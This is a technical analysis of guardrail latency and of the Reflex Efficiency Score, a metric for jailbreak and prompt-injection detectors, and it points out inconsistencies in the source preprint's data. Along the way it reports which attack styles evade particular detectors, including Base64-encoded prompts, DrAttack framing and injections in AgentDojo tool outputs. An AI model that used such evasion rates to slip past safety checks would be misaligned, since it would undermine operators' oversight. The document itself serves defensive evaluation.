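| Guardrail latency (ms) | Added delay, one after the other (ms) | Added delay, side by side (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 250 | 250 | 0 |
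| 720 | 720 | 320 |
| 1,040 | 1,040 | 640 |

When the guardrail runs in parallel with the main model, the user cannot tell a 50 ms guardrail from a 250 ms one. An operator who accepts lower recall to get the faster detector therefore gains nothing. A main model that reasons at length before it answers leaves even more time for the check.

The formula holds only if the two models do not slow each other down, as they might on a shared card. The operator also pays to run the main model on prompts that the guardrail then blocks. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the detector blocked about 54,900, so this would happen on 5.5 percent of traffic, a modest cost for most chatbots. Checking first is still better if each call to the main model is very expensive, or if the check is meant to keep certain text, such as personal data, from reaching an outside provider.

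An application that runs an agent must hold back the agent's actions, as well as its text, until the guardrail's verdict arrives. Otherwise, the agent could delete a file or send an email before the check finishes.

### Checking the output

The delay from an output check is harder to hide because chatbots normally stream their answers, displaying each piece of text as the model writes it.

Suppose the main model produces its first token at 0.4 seconds and then writes 50 tokens per second. A 300-token answer is complete after 6.4 seconds. If the guardrail reads the complete answer and takes 0.13 seconds, the user gets the answer at 6.5 seconds. The finished answer is only 0.13 seconds late, but the first words appear 6.1 seconds later than they would have with streaming. The longer delay matters more to a person watching the screen, while only the 0.13 seconds matters to a program that waits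 for the complete answer anyway.

Checking the answer in pieces reduces the wait. With pieces of 50 tokens, the first is complete at about 1.4 seconds and the user sees it at 1.5. The guardrail checks each piece while the main model writes the next, so the rest follows at the normal pace. But the guardrail now runs six times instead of once. If it rereads the whole answer each time, it processes 1,050 tokens instead of 300. If it reads only the newest piece, it can miss harm that is clear only from two pieces together. Shorter pieces would put text on the screen sooner but make both problems worse.

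The operator can also display the text at once and remove it if the guardrail flags it. This adds no delay to a harmless answer, but in the same example the user could see more than 50 tokens of a harmful answer before it disappears. That may be acceptable for rude language in a chat window. It is a poor safeguard against instructions for a weapon, and it cannot work where another program acts on the text as it arrives.

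### Why averages mislead

Artificial Analysis and Waibl et al. both publish average latencies, but an average can be far from the delay of almost every request. For example, PIGuard's overall average of 0.21 seconds in BELLS-O is far from its average on any of the six datasets.

The problem is worse for checks that run alongside the main model. If a guardrail takes 100 ms for 95 percent of requests and two seconds for the other 5 percent, its average is 195 ms. With the main model's first token at 400 ms, one request in 20 waits an extra 1.6 seconds, so the average added delay is 80 ms. Applying the formula to the 195 ms average gives zero instead. The operator has to apply the formula to each request before summarising the results.

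P95 doesn't show the slow requests either. It is 100 ms, because exactly 95 percent of requests finish within that time, while P99 is two seconds.

Estimating P99 takes many measurements. In a run of 450 requests, only four or five lie above it, so a brief network fault could change the figure substantially. P95 is steadier because about 22 requests lie above it. Sending requests one at a time also leaves out the slow requests that queues cause, which are often the ones an operator most needs to know about.

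Latency percentiles for the guardrail and the main model cannot simply be added, because the two may be slow on different requests or on the same long ones. The reliable method is to send the same traffic through the whole application with and without the guardrail and compare the two distributions of waiting times.

### Agents repeat the delay

An agent works in steps, such as opening a page, running a command or editing a file. A guardrail that checks every action before the agent carries it out adds its latency at each step. Lin and colleagues timed several guardrails used in this way. The last column shows their figures multiplied by 20, which gives the total delay over 20 steps.

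| Guardrail | Time per call (s) | Time over 20 steps (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.016–0.034 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.13–0.45 | 2.6–8.9 |
| GuardAgent | 5.3–7.0 | 107–141 |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 | 146–388 |

GuardAgent turns safety requirements into checks that a program can run, and SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's consequences. At these speeds, either would add minutes to a 20-step task. DreamGuard is faster partly because it updates a fixed-size summary at each step instead of rereading the whole history. If every step adds the same amount of text, a guardrail that rereads everything processes 210 steps' worth of text over a 20-step task, while one that reads only the new text processes 20. A server can avoid some of this work by storing its results for the earlier text.

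DreamGuard, which Lin and colleagues built themselves, was fast but did not always have the best detection. On AgentDojo, a set of tool-using tasks with prompt injections, it stopped 29.4 percent of safe runs, while Llama Guard 4 stopped 6.3 percent and had a higher F1. When a guardrail stops a task by mistake, the user loses far more time than DreamGuard's speed saves.

Slow checks, which a chatbot user meets only occasionally, also become hard to avoid in a long agent task. If each check independently has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the P95 latency, a 20-step task with one check per step has a 64 percent chance of at least one such delay. For P99, the chance is 18 percent.

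Timing the whole task captures these effects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator, in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They divided the average time per task with a guardrail by the average time without one, so a ratio of 1 means no added delay. They also measured the time spent in the guardrail alone. The results below are for 300 safe tasks with GPT-4o as the planner.

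| Guardrail | How it checks | Guardrail time per task (s) | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules before each action | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, eight set-ups | One call to a fine-tuned model, before or after planning | 0.12–0.60 | 0.96–1.15 |
| MADRA | Several model agents debate the instruction | 9.72 | 2.67 |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts rules to the scene and checks the plan | 7.59 | 2.77 |
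| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about each action | 22.81 | 4.45 |

Blocked tasks end early and lower the average time, so EMBGuard's ratio of 0.96 does not mean that it makes the agent work faster. The same effect lowers the ratio for RoboSafe, which wrongly stopped 91 percent of the safe tasks and still had the highest ratio. Its delay on tasks that it allows to finish is probably even greater. AgentSpec's rules take practically no time, so its ratio of 1.03 suggests that differences of a few percent may also be ordinary variation between runs. RoboGuard has a higher ratio than MADRA even though its own checks take less time, probably because it sends rejected plans back to the agent, which then has to plan again. This replanning counts toward the added delay but not toward the guardrail's latency.

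Wang and colleagues also timed how long each guardrail took to stop an attack. When the text-only Llama Guard checked the instruction before planning, the tasks it blocked took 2 to 6 percent as long as the same tasks without a guardrail. When it checked the finished plan, they took 30 to 88 percent as long. With AgentSpec, blocked tasks took 51 to 115 percent as long, because the agent had already planned and often begun to act before the rules caught anything. A check that takes no time to run can therefore stop an attack later than one that needs a model call. But checking earlier can be less accurate. Against one type of automated attack, the text-only EMBGuard missed 65 percent of harmful tasks before planning and 35 percent after it.

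### Does real-time use require less than 100 ms?

Ahmed and colleagues and *Persona Guardrail* both use a 100 ms limit, which resembles an old rule of thumb in interface design. A response within about 100 ms feels immediate, and a delay of more than about a second begins to interrupt a person's train of thought. But the rule applies to the whole response time, so a chatbot that takes 400 ms to produce its first token misses the 100 ms mark even without a guardrail.

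Neither BELLS-O nor the Artificial Analysis comparison tests how users react to longer waits, so neither supports a particular latency cut-off. Artificial Analysis treats latency mostly as a way to choose between models that are already accurate enough, but recognises that a real-time deadline can rule out the strongest ones.

Whether 100 ms is a sensible limit depends on the application. An extra 100 ms is a large change for a code-completion tool that otherwise responds in 150 ms. For a chatbot that produces its first token at 400 ms, a 100 ms check would lengthen the wait by a quarter if it ran before the main model and add nothing if it ran alongside it. Over a 20-step agent task, 100 ms per step adds two seconds, which is hard to notice if the task takes several minutes. A limit set as a share of the application's normal response time, as in *Persona Guardrail*, handles these cases better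 than a single fixed limit.

A fixed latency limit can also exclude guardrails that would add little delay in practice. Waibl and colleagues give latencies for 22 guardrails on content-moderation prompts. Only ShieldGemma 2B averages less than 100 ms, and at its tested setting it misses more than 80 percent of the harmful prompts. Twelve of the 22 average less than 400 ms, including Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has the highest recall. If those times held on the operator's hardware and traffic, a chatbot that takes 400 ms to produce its first token could run any of the twelve alongside the main model with little or no added delay on most requests.

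## The Reflex Efficiency Score: its formula and reported results

The Reflex Efficiency Score (RES) divides a guardrail's recall by the logarithm of its latency, so a guardrail scores well if it catches most attacks and answers quickly. Ahmed and colleagues proposed it in August 2026 in the preprint that presents Reflex-Guard. Seven of the nine systems they rank with it are versions of Reflex-Guard.

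### The case for a small local detector

Ahmed and colleagues argue that existing guardrails are too slow for real-time use. They estimate that language-model judges and cloud moderation services add about 250 to 900 ms to each request, which exceeds the 100 ms limit they set. They also argue that sending users' prompts to an outside company creates a privacy problem. They designed Reflex-Guard to run on the operator's own machine, which avoids both problems.

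Fast guardrails existed before this. Besides iad-v3, *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* covers a commercial service, enkrypt-api, that took 53 ms. The estimate of 250 to 900 ms fits general models and some larger guard models better than it fits guardrails as a whole.

Reflex-Guard applies its pattern rules, embedding model and classifier in turn. The first step also decodes encoded text, such as Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols. In one test, Reflex-Guard caught all 100 Base64-encoded harmful prompts, but only 7 percent when Ahmed and colleagues left this step out. The embedding model, bge-small-en-v1.5, has 33 million parameters and turns each prompt into 384 numbers. The default threshold for the classifier's score is 0.25.

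Ahmed and colleagues trained seven classifiers for the last step. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the 384 numbers and converts it into a probability. K-nearest neighbours (KNN) finds the five training prompts with the most similar embeddings and bases its prediction on their labels. The other five (random forest, AdaBoost, XGBoost, LightGBM and HistGradientBoosting) each combine many decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests on the numbers.

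### Data and timing

The preprint describes a training set of 26,000 prompts and a test set of 4,568:

| Source | Training | Test | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team, harmful | 13,000 | 0 | Selected from 160,583 prompts |
| JailbreakHub/DAN, harmful | 0 | 968 | Near-duplicates removed from 1,000 prompts |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 0 | 800 | 100 prompts reworded by back-translation and synonym replacement |
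| MultiJail Bengali, harmful | 0 | 800 | 315 prompts paraphrased |
| AlpacaEval, harmless | 13,000 | 2,000 | Sampled |

In this design, none of the harmful test prompts comes from a source used in training, so the test should show how well the classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks. But the 2,568 harmful prompts derive from only 1,383 originals, so many are closely related, and together they provide less information than 2,568 independent prompts would.

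The source of the harmless prompts is unclear. EvalScope's *alpaca eval* page lists only 805 samples in AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, far fewer than 15,000. Ahmed and colleagues also cite Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) and may have meant the similarly named training set it describes, which has 52,000 instructions generated by a language model. If those are the harmless prompts, the measured FPR is weak evidence of how often Reflex-Guard would block real users, whose requests are messier.

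Ahmed and colleagues measured Reflex-Guard's speed on a Tesla T4 GPU in Google Colab, a service that rents out computers by the session. After ten warm-up runs, they timed 100 randomly chosen test prompts one at a time.

### The formula

RES = 100 × recall / log₂(latency in ms + 1)

Recall is a fraction between 0 and 1, and latency is the mean end-to-end time. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to get that number, so log₂(256) is 8. Adding 1 to the latency keeps the logarithm above zero even for a detector that takes less than a millisecond.

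The version with logistic regression has a recall of 0.9473 and a mean latency of 48.92 ms:

1. 100 × 0.9473 = 94.73
2. log₂(48.92 + 1) = log₂(49.92) = 5.642
3. 94.73 / 5.642 = 16.79

Ahmed and colleagues use a logarithm so that the penalty grows more slowly than latency. They say that cutting latency from 100 to 50 ms is usually worth more than cutting it from 50 to 25 ms, but their formula rewards the second cut more. At a recall of 95 percent, the first cut raises RES by about 2.5 points and the second by about 3.5.

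They also define a version with an adjustable exponent, α, between 0 and 1:

RES_α = 100 × recall^α / log₂(latency in ms + 1)

At α = 1 this is the original score, and at α = 0 only latency counts. Ahmed and colleagues offer the exponent so that operators can adjust the score to their own priorities, but within this range operators can only reduce the weight of recall. With the published figures, HistGradientBoosting, which has the highest recall, would need an α of about 1.6 to rank above logistic regression.

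### The published ranking

| Detector | RES | Mean latency (ms) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16.79 | 48.92 | 94.73 |
| HistGradientBoosting | 16.67 | 52.87 | 95.89 |
| XGBoost | 16.11 | 56.85 | 94.32 |
| LightGBM | 15.83 | 65.24 | 95.76 |
| KNN | 13.91 | 71.45 | 85.97 |
| AdaBoost | 13.53 | 113.28 | 92.52 |
| Random forest | 12.70 | 179.67 | 95.18 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 11.90 | 255.00 | 95.20 |
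| SafeDecoding | 9.80 | 723.00 | 93.10 |

All nine scores are calculated correctly from the recall and latency listed beside them. Logistic regression scores 41 percent higher than Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, and 71 percent higher than SafeDecoding, a defence that changes how the main model generates its answer.

Ahmed and colleagues place logistic regression and HistGradientBoosting on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other detector beats either of them on recall or latency without doing worse on the other measure. They exclude LightGBM because HistGradientBoosting has higher recall and lower latency. From this they conclude that logistic regression is the best choice for maximum speed, but later in the preprint they recommend LightGBM for that purpose.

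### A second set of latencies changes the order

The advice is contradictory because the measurements conflict. A separate latency table in the preprint gives a different end-to-end mean for every version of Reflex-Guard. The last column below shows the RES calculated from those means and the published recalls.

| Classifier | Mean (ms) | P50 (ms) | P99 (ms) | RES from this mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
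| LightGBM | 54.88 | 41.71 | 284.73 | 16.50 |
| Logistic regression | 53.17 | 40.85 | 325.80 | 16.45 |
| HistGradientBoosting | 69.81 | 53.34 | 463.53 | 15.60 |
| XGBoost | 85.90 | 65.60 | 540.61 | 14.64 |
| AdaBoost | 116.93 | 99.52 | 355.44 | 13.44 |
| KNN | 88.67 | 71.81 | 491.72 | 13.25 |
| Random forest | 193.97 | 181.53 | 422.88 | 12.51 |

LightGBM moves from fourth place to first. It also joins the Pareto frontier, because HistGradientBoosting now takes 15 ms longer for an extra 0.13 points of recall. Logistic regression stays on the frontier because it is the fastest version by mean latency.

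Ahmed and colleagues do not explain why the two sets differ. The sets may come from separate runs on a rented machine whose speed varied. A fixed overhead included in only one set cannot explain the difference, because LightGBM's mean is 10 ms lower in the second set while the other six means are higher.

Such variation is easily enough to change the order at the top of the ranking. Logistic regression ranks first in the published results, but it would fall behind HistGradientBoosting if its mean latency rose by 1.4 ms. With only 100 timed prompts, a single request that takes 326 ms instead of 41 ms raises the mean by 2.9 ms.

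LightGBM probably deserves first place. It also leads if the formula uses the median or P99 from the second set, or the component times, which cover only the embedding and the classifier. But the component times are 37.59 ms for LightGBM and 37.97 ms for logistic regression, so the two are practically tied. Ahmed and colleagues could test the order by timing several thousand requests per classifier on one machine, alternating between classifiers so that any slow period affects all of them.

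The abstract combines results from two classifiers when it reports a recall of 95.9 percent at an end-to-end latency of 37.6 ms. The recall is HistGradientBoosting's, and the latency is LightGBM's component time. This mix-up matters little, because LightGBM's own recall is 95.8 percent. The larger error is calling 37.6 ms an end-to-end latency, because LightGBM's end-to-end mean is 54.88 or 65.24 ms, depending on the table. Both means are below the 100 ms limit, but LightGBM's P99 of 285 ms exceeds it.

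### The recall figures do not fit the described test set

The published recall for logistic regression, 94.73 percent, is impossible on the test set that Ahmed and colleagues describe, which has 2,568 harmful prompts. Catching 2,432 of them gives a recall of 94.70 percent, and catching 2,433 gives 94.74 percent. The published recall figures for four other classifiers are also impossible on this test set.

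All seven recalls do fit a test set with 3,114 harmful prompts, the number a random fifth of the whole collection would contain. The published accuracy and precision also suggest that about 51 percent of the test prompts were harmful, as in the whole collection, rather than the 56 percent in the described test set.

The most likely explanation is that Ahmed and colleagues calculated these figures on a random fifth of all their data. About five in six harmful test prompts would then have come from the Anthropic data, the main source of harmful training prompts. Reworded copies of the same JailbreakBench prompt could also have ended up in both the training and test sets. The recall would therefore mostly measure how well the classifiers recognise familiar kinds of prompt. Ahmed and colleagues label the results "in-distribution", which supports this explanation but conflicts with their description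 of the test set. On such a split, the FPR of logistic regression would be about 6.7 percent, near the low end of the range calculated earlier.

In separate tests on new attack types, HistGradientBoosting at the default threshold caught all 60 prompts with GCG-style suffixes, which are strings of seemingly random tokens that an attacker adds to a request. At the same threshold, it caught none of the 60 DrAttack prompts, which hide the request in a research or educational setting, although it could catch them at a much lower threshold. The RES uses one overall recall per detector and does not include these results.

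This first version of the preprint still has unfilled template text where the authors' biographies should be, so some of the inconsistencies may be drafting errors that a revision could correct.

### The quoted baselines

Ahmed and colleagues took the results for Llama Guard 2 and SafeDecoding from earlier work instead of running either system, and they acknowledge that the hardware and software differed. The original publications do not contain these results.

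Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2 reports an F1 of 0.915 and an FPR of 4.0 percent on an internal test set, but gives no latency or overall recall. A recall of 95.2 percent would mean that the model misses 4.8 percent of harmful items. In Meta's breakdown by type of harm, it misses more than that in ten of eleven categories, including 27.7 percent for self-harm, so the 95.2 percent figure probably comes from an easier test.

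An independent test shows how much recall and latency can vary. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, ran Llama Guard 2 on an NVIDIA A30 card. The model took 168 ms per prompt and detected 7 of 100 adversarial prompts. The detection rate is low partly because the test includes topics outside the model's harm categories, such as software supply chains and data poisoning. Llama Guard 2 would have an RES of 12.9, just ahead of random forest, with the quoted recall and the latency from this test, and an RES of 0.9 with both figures from this test.

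SafeDecoding does not belong in a ranking of detectors because it never returns a decision to allow or block, so it has no recall in the sense used for the other systems. The method, described in *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), makes the main model more likely to refuse harmful requests. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on refusals, then combines the two models' probabilities for the first two tokens of each answer. Xu and colleagues measure attack success instead of recall. On Vicuna, an open chatbot model, six types of jailbreak succeeded 40 to 100 percent of the time without the defence and 0 to 9 percent of the time with it.

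The SafeDecoding paper reports that the method increases the average time per token by 3 percent on one model and 7 percent on another. This would add about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to an answer that normally takes six seconds. The paper contains neither the 723 ms nor the 93.1 percent recall in the RES table. If the 723 ms includes the time to write an answer, it measures something different from Reflex-Guard's latency, which ends before the main model starts.

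The two recalls come from different tests, so the RES lead over Llama Guard 2 does not reliably measure how much better Reflex-Guard is. The difference in speed is more credible. Llama Guard 2 has about 240 times as many parameters as Reflex-Guard's embedding model, so it should be much slower on the same GPU. To match the top published RES at its quoted recall, Llama Guard 2 would have to answer in about 50 ms, which is a fifth of its quoted latency and less than a third of the time that Shahin and Alsmadi measured.

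But both baselines date from 2024, and the preprint leaves out faster guardrails that would be closer competitors. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 67.70 ms for an 8-billion-parameter guard model that classifies prompts directly, and 29.36 ms for a 1-billion-parameter one. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports 7.81 to 14.57 ms for its detectors on an H100, a far more powerful card than the T4. Reflex-Guard might be faster than some of these on equal hardware, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test that.

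## What the Reflex Efficiency Score rewards

Applying the Reflex Efficiency Score (RES) formula to detectors with known strengths and weaknesses is one way to test whether it is sound. New measurements could correct the errors in the published ranking, but they would not test the formula. The RES values below are calculated from published results or stated assumptions.

### Where the score works

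RES requires only recall and latency, which many papers now report. A detector with higher recall and lower latency than another always gets the higher score. The logarithm also keeps latency from dominating the score. At equal recall, a detector that takes one second scores 43 percent lower than one that takes 50 ms. If the formula divided by latency itself, the slower detector would score 95 percent lower.

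Waibl and colleagues give latencies for 22 guardrails on the content-moderation prompts in BELLS-O, and the RES ranks these guardrails sensibly. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (94.9 percent recall, 190 ms) and PolyGuard-Qwen (92.9 percent, 170 ms) share first place with an RES of 12.5. The general model gpt-oss-120b has nearly the same recall but takes 720 ms and scores 9.8. ShieldGemma 2B is the fastest of the 22, but its recall is so low that it comes last with 3.7. An operator could reasonably use this ranking to choose a handful of guardrails for closer testing.

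RES does not include the false positive rate (FPR), but the ranking works here because all but one of the detectors have an FPR of 2.3 percent or less. The exception is Lakera Guard, which wrongly flagged 20.3 percent of the harmless prompts. Its RES is 11.6, the same as that of ThinkGuard, which flagged none of them.

### False positives do not count

On prompt injection, Lakera Guard has a recall of 95.6 percent and an FPR of 14.4 percent, while PIGuard has a recall of 92.1 percent and an FPR of 0.3 percent. Both have a listed latency of 0.21 seconds. Lakera Guard's RES is 12.38 and PIGuard's is 11.93.

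If these rates held for a service with one million requests a day, 0.1 percent of them attacks, Lakera Guard would catch 35 more attacks a day than PIGuard. But it would also block about 141,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 4,000 for each extra attack it caught, which few operators would accept.

On the injection data alone, PIGuard takes about 0.03 seconds, which gives it an RES of 18.6 and the top rank. Its low FPR doesn't affect this score, which would still be 18.6 if PIGuard wrongly blocked nine out of ten harmless requests.

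The problem is clearer in the jailbreak results. Of the 19 guardrails that Waibl and colleagues tested, the four with the highest RES are all specialised detectors with high FPRs. The table compares them with two general models. Figures marked "about" are midpoints of published intervals.

| Guardrail | Recall (%) | FPR (%) | Latency (s) | RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | about 63 | about 50 | 0.02 | 14.4 |
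| Lakera Guard | 95.3 | 81.9 | 0.21 | 12.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | about 52 | about 31 | 0.03 | 10.5 |
| PIGuard | 72.7 | 58.5 | 0.21 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 15.9 | 1.25 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 7.6 | 0.95 | 8.2 |

LLM Guard ranks first by Reflex Efficiency Score (RES), although it flags 63 percent of the harmful prompts and 50 percent of the harmless ones. A program that blocked 63 percent of all prompts at random would do only slightly worse. Labelling the harmless prompts differently would change the false positive rates but not the RES ranking.

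Leaving out the FPR also makes the score easy to inflate. Lowering a detector's threshold doesn't slow it down and never lowers recall. In the threshold tests by Ahmed and colleagues, recall rises from 95.9 percent at the default threshold of 0.25 to 99.2 percent at 0.01. At the published latency, this would raise the RES of HistGradientBoosting from 16.67 to 17.25 and put it ahead of logistic regression. HistGradientBoosting would reach its highest possible score, 17.39, at a threshold of zero, where it would block everything.

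A rule that blocks everything without using a model would have an RES of about 727 if it took 0.1 ms, which is 43 times the best published score. A fast detector can also score well with low recall. A word filter that catches only 20 percent of attacks but takes 1 ms scores 20, higher than every version of Reflex-Guard.

### How much recall a millisecond can replace

A detector with 85 percent recall at 50 ms has the same RES as one with 99.8 percent at 100 ms. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first misses 150 and the second misses 2. An operator who follows the score would accept 148 more missed attacks to save 50 ms per request. That tradeoff might be reasonable for a filter against rude language in a voice assistant, but probably not for one that screens requests about weapons.

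The loss of detection that a speedup can offset also changes with latency. In the table below, the slower detector always has a recall of 95 percent, so it misses 50 of 1,000 attacks. The faster one takes half as long, and the last two columns show how much worse its detection can be before it no longer has the higher score.

| Slower detector (ms) | Faster detector (ms) | Recall at which they tie (%) | Attacks missed by the faster one, per 1,000 |
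|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 85.2 | 148 |
| 100 | 50 | 80.9 | 191 |
| 20 | 10 | 74.8 | 252 |
| 2 | 1 | 59.9 | 401 |

Under the Reflex Efficiency Score, saving 400 ms, which users would notice, makes up for 98 additional missed attacks, while saving a single millisecond, which they would not notice, makes up for 351.

Ahmed and colleagues wanted latency cuts to raise the score less when latency is already low, but dividing by the logarithm makes them raise it more. Each halving of latency lowers the logarithm by about one, which changes the result more when the logarithm is small. If the formula subtracted a multiple of the logarithm from recall instead, each halving would add about the same number of points.

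### Units and hardware can change the order

The unit used for latency can change which detector scores higher. Suppose one detector has 95 percent recall at 60 ms and another has 85 percent at 50 ms. The first scores higher, 16.0 to 15.0, if latency is in milliseconds, but converting the same latencies to seconds puts the second ahead, 1,208 to 1,130.

The order changes because the formula adds 1 to the latency, which is one millisecond in one case and one second in the other. When latencies are much longer than this unit, the logarithm changes slowly, so recall decides most comparisons. When they are much shorter, RES is almost proportional to recall divided by latency, so speed matters far more. Ahmed and colleagues specify milliseconds, so their own ranking is consistent, but they don't explain why one millisecond should be the dividing line.

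Faster hardware has a similar effect. On a slow card, a detector with 95 percent recall at 100 ms scores 14.3, and one with 80 percent recall at 50 ms scores 14.1. On a card four times as fast, the latencies fall to 25 and 12.5 ms, and the second detector leads by 21.3 to 20.2, even though it now saves the user only 12.5 ms instead of 50.

### Limits, hidden delay and slow requests

The formula does not include the 100 ms limit that Ahmed and colleagues set. At 95 percent recall, raising latency from 99 to 101 ms lowers RES by only 0.06 points. An operator with a strict 100 ms deadline would have to reject the slower detector, while either detector would meet a 300 ms deadline.

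RES also uses the guardrail's own latency, which may differ from the delay the user experiences. In the earlier example, the main model takes 400 ms to produce its first token, so a check that runs alongside it adds no delay at either 50 or 250 ms. But a detector with 68 percent recall at 50 ms scores slightly higher than one with 95 percent recall at 250 ms, by 12.0 to 11.9. Choosing the higher-scoring detector would mean missing 270 more of every 1,000 attacks without shortening the user's wait.

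Using added delay in the formula doesn't solve this. When the added delay is zero, the formula divides by the logarithm of 0 + 1, which is zero. Some delays in the survey of jailbreak defences by Wang and colleagues were negative, and the logarithm is undefined for delays below −1 ms.

Finally, a mean can hide the slowest requests. Suppose two detectors both have 95 percent recall. One always takes 60 ms and scores 16.0. The other takes 30 ms for 98 percent of requests and one second for the rest, so its mean is 49.4 ms and its score is 16.8. At one million requests a day, the detector with the higher RES would take one second on 20,000 of them.

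### Repair 1: recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The most important fix is to set each detector's threshold so that all have the same FPR, and then compare their recall. Prompt-injection research already does this, for example in Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) and in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). *PromptShield* (2025) shows why default thresholds are a poor basis for comparison. At its default of 0.5, Meta's PromptGuard caught only 22.82 percent of attacks, and its FPR of 2.91 percent would still mean wrongly blocking about 29,000 of every million benign requests.

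*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this repair can change a ranking. The team at eBay tested four detectors on 47,611 inputs. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, had a mean latency of 3,890 ms. Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability, had a mean of 191 ms. The small and large versions of Prompt Guard 2 took 46 and 44 ms.

| Detector | Recall, default (%) | FPR, default (%) | RES, default | Recall at 1% FPR (%) | RES at 1% FPR |
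|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 82.9 | 13.0 | 6.95 | 8.4 | 0.70 |
| Jev | 35.1 | 4.8 | 4.63 | 12.5 | 1.65 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 9.2 | 14.3 | 1.66 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 6.8 | 10.0 | 1.24 | 1.2 | 0.22 |

The judge scores 50 percent higher than Jev at the default thresholds, but less than half of Jev's score at 1 percent FPR. The order of the two Prompt Guard 2 versions also reverses. The repaired score no longer includes the recall that the judge gains by blocking many harmless inputs.

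But the new winner catches only one attack in eight, so a detector can rank first without being good enough to use. Lan and colleagues conclude that none of the four could be trusted to block inputs on its own at a low FPR. Their test data are unusual, since 88 percent of the inputs are attacks and about three quarters come from one benchmark, so the absolute figures may not apply elsewhere.

Fixing the FPR doesn't stop very fast rules from getting the highest score either. A program that blocks 1 percent of inputs at random has a recall and an FPR of 1 percent. If it takes 0.1 ms, its RES is 7.3, higher than any score in the table.

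Someone also has to choose the FPR. Even at 1 percent, a service with one million requests a day would wrongly block almost 10,000 of them. Low FPRs are also hard to measure. In a test set with 300 harmless prompts, 1 percent is three prompts, so a few unusual ones can change the threshold a lot. A general model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so Lan and colleagues asked their judge for a probability.

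The repaired RES still depends on the choice of test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that PIGuard's recall at 1 percent FPR was 95.1 percent on BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and code answers. Its recall was 52.7 percent on tool outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents, and 2.1 percent on tool outputs from AgentDojo. If PIGuard took 30 ms per input, its repaired RES would be 19.2 on BIPIA, 10.6 on τ-bench and 0.4 on AgentDojo. Even these recalls may overstate performance in real use, because the study set each threshold on the same harmless items it used for the test, while an operator has to set it in advance.

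A guardrail's FPR on one kind of text is a poor guide to its FPR on another. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages and 66.9 percent of the harmless τ-bench outputs. The effect of each false positive also varies. PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, but this would have stopped 59.8 percent of the tasks, since one flag is enough to end a task. In its agent test, *LlamaFirewall* sets each threshold so that false positives reduce the agent's usefulness by 3 percent. This is closer to what an operator cares about, but it requires running the whole agent at several thresholds.

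### Repair 2: a reference latency

The problem with units disappears if the formula divides latency by a reference value, *L*₀, before taking the logarithm:

100 × recall / log₂(1 + latency / *L*₀)

The ratio is the same in seconds and milliseconds. The original RES is the special case in which *L*₀ is 1 ms.

The choice of *L*₀ still affects the ranking. Setting it to the 100 ms limit, as an operator might naturally do, gives speed more weight. In the earlier comparison, the detector with 85 percent recall at 50 ms outscores the one with 95 percent at 60 ms once *L*₀ exceeds about 28 ms. With *L*₀ at 100 ms, the score of the rule that blocks everything rises from 727 to about 69,000.

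*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference latency without a logarithm. It tests models that check whether a web agent has broken a policy, and ranks them by Efficiency-Adjusted F1, which is F1 × 1,000 ms / latency. The 1,000 ms multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect the order. A faster card also leaves the order unchanged if it speeds up every model by the same factor. This stable ranking is an advantage over RES.

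The disadvantage is that halving the latency doubles the score, so a fast model can outscore one with a much higher F1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with an F1 of 0.53 at 25.6 ms, scores 20.9, while Gemma-3-12B, with an F1 of 0.88 at 51.3 ms, scores 17.1. F1 penalizes false positives, but not enough to keep the score from being gamed. About 42 percent of the cases in the benchmark are violations, so a rule that flags every case has an F1 of about 0.6. If that rule took 1 ms, it would score about 600, against 38.9 for the highest-scoring model that Wen and colleagues tested.

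### Repair 3: P95 instead of the mean

Using P95 latency instead of the mean gives more weight to slow requests, but it often leaves the ranking unchanged. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, every detector's P95 is 1.6 to 1.7 times its mean. With P95 in the formula and the default thresholds, the judge scores 6.5, Jev scores 4.3, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 score 1.5 and 1.1, which is the same ranking as with the mean.

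Using P95 can also increase the lead of a detector with occasional long delays. The detector that takes 30 ms for 98 percent of requests and a second for the rest has a P95 of 30 ms, so its score rises from 16.8 to 19.2, while the steady 60 ms detector stays at 16.0. P99 would reflect the slow requests and lower that detector's score to 9.5, but it is harder to estimate, and tests without realistic traffic would still miss delays from queues.

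### Repair 4: an exponent above 1

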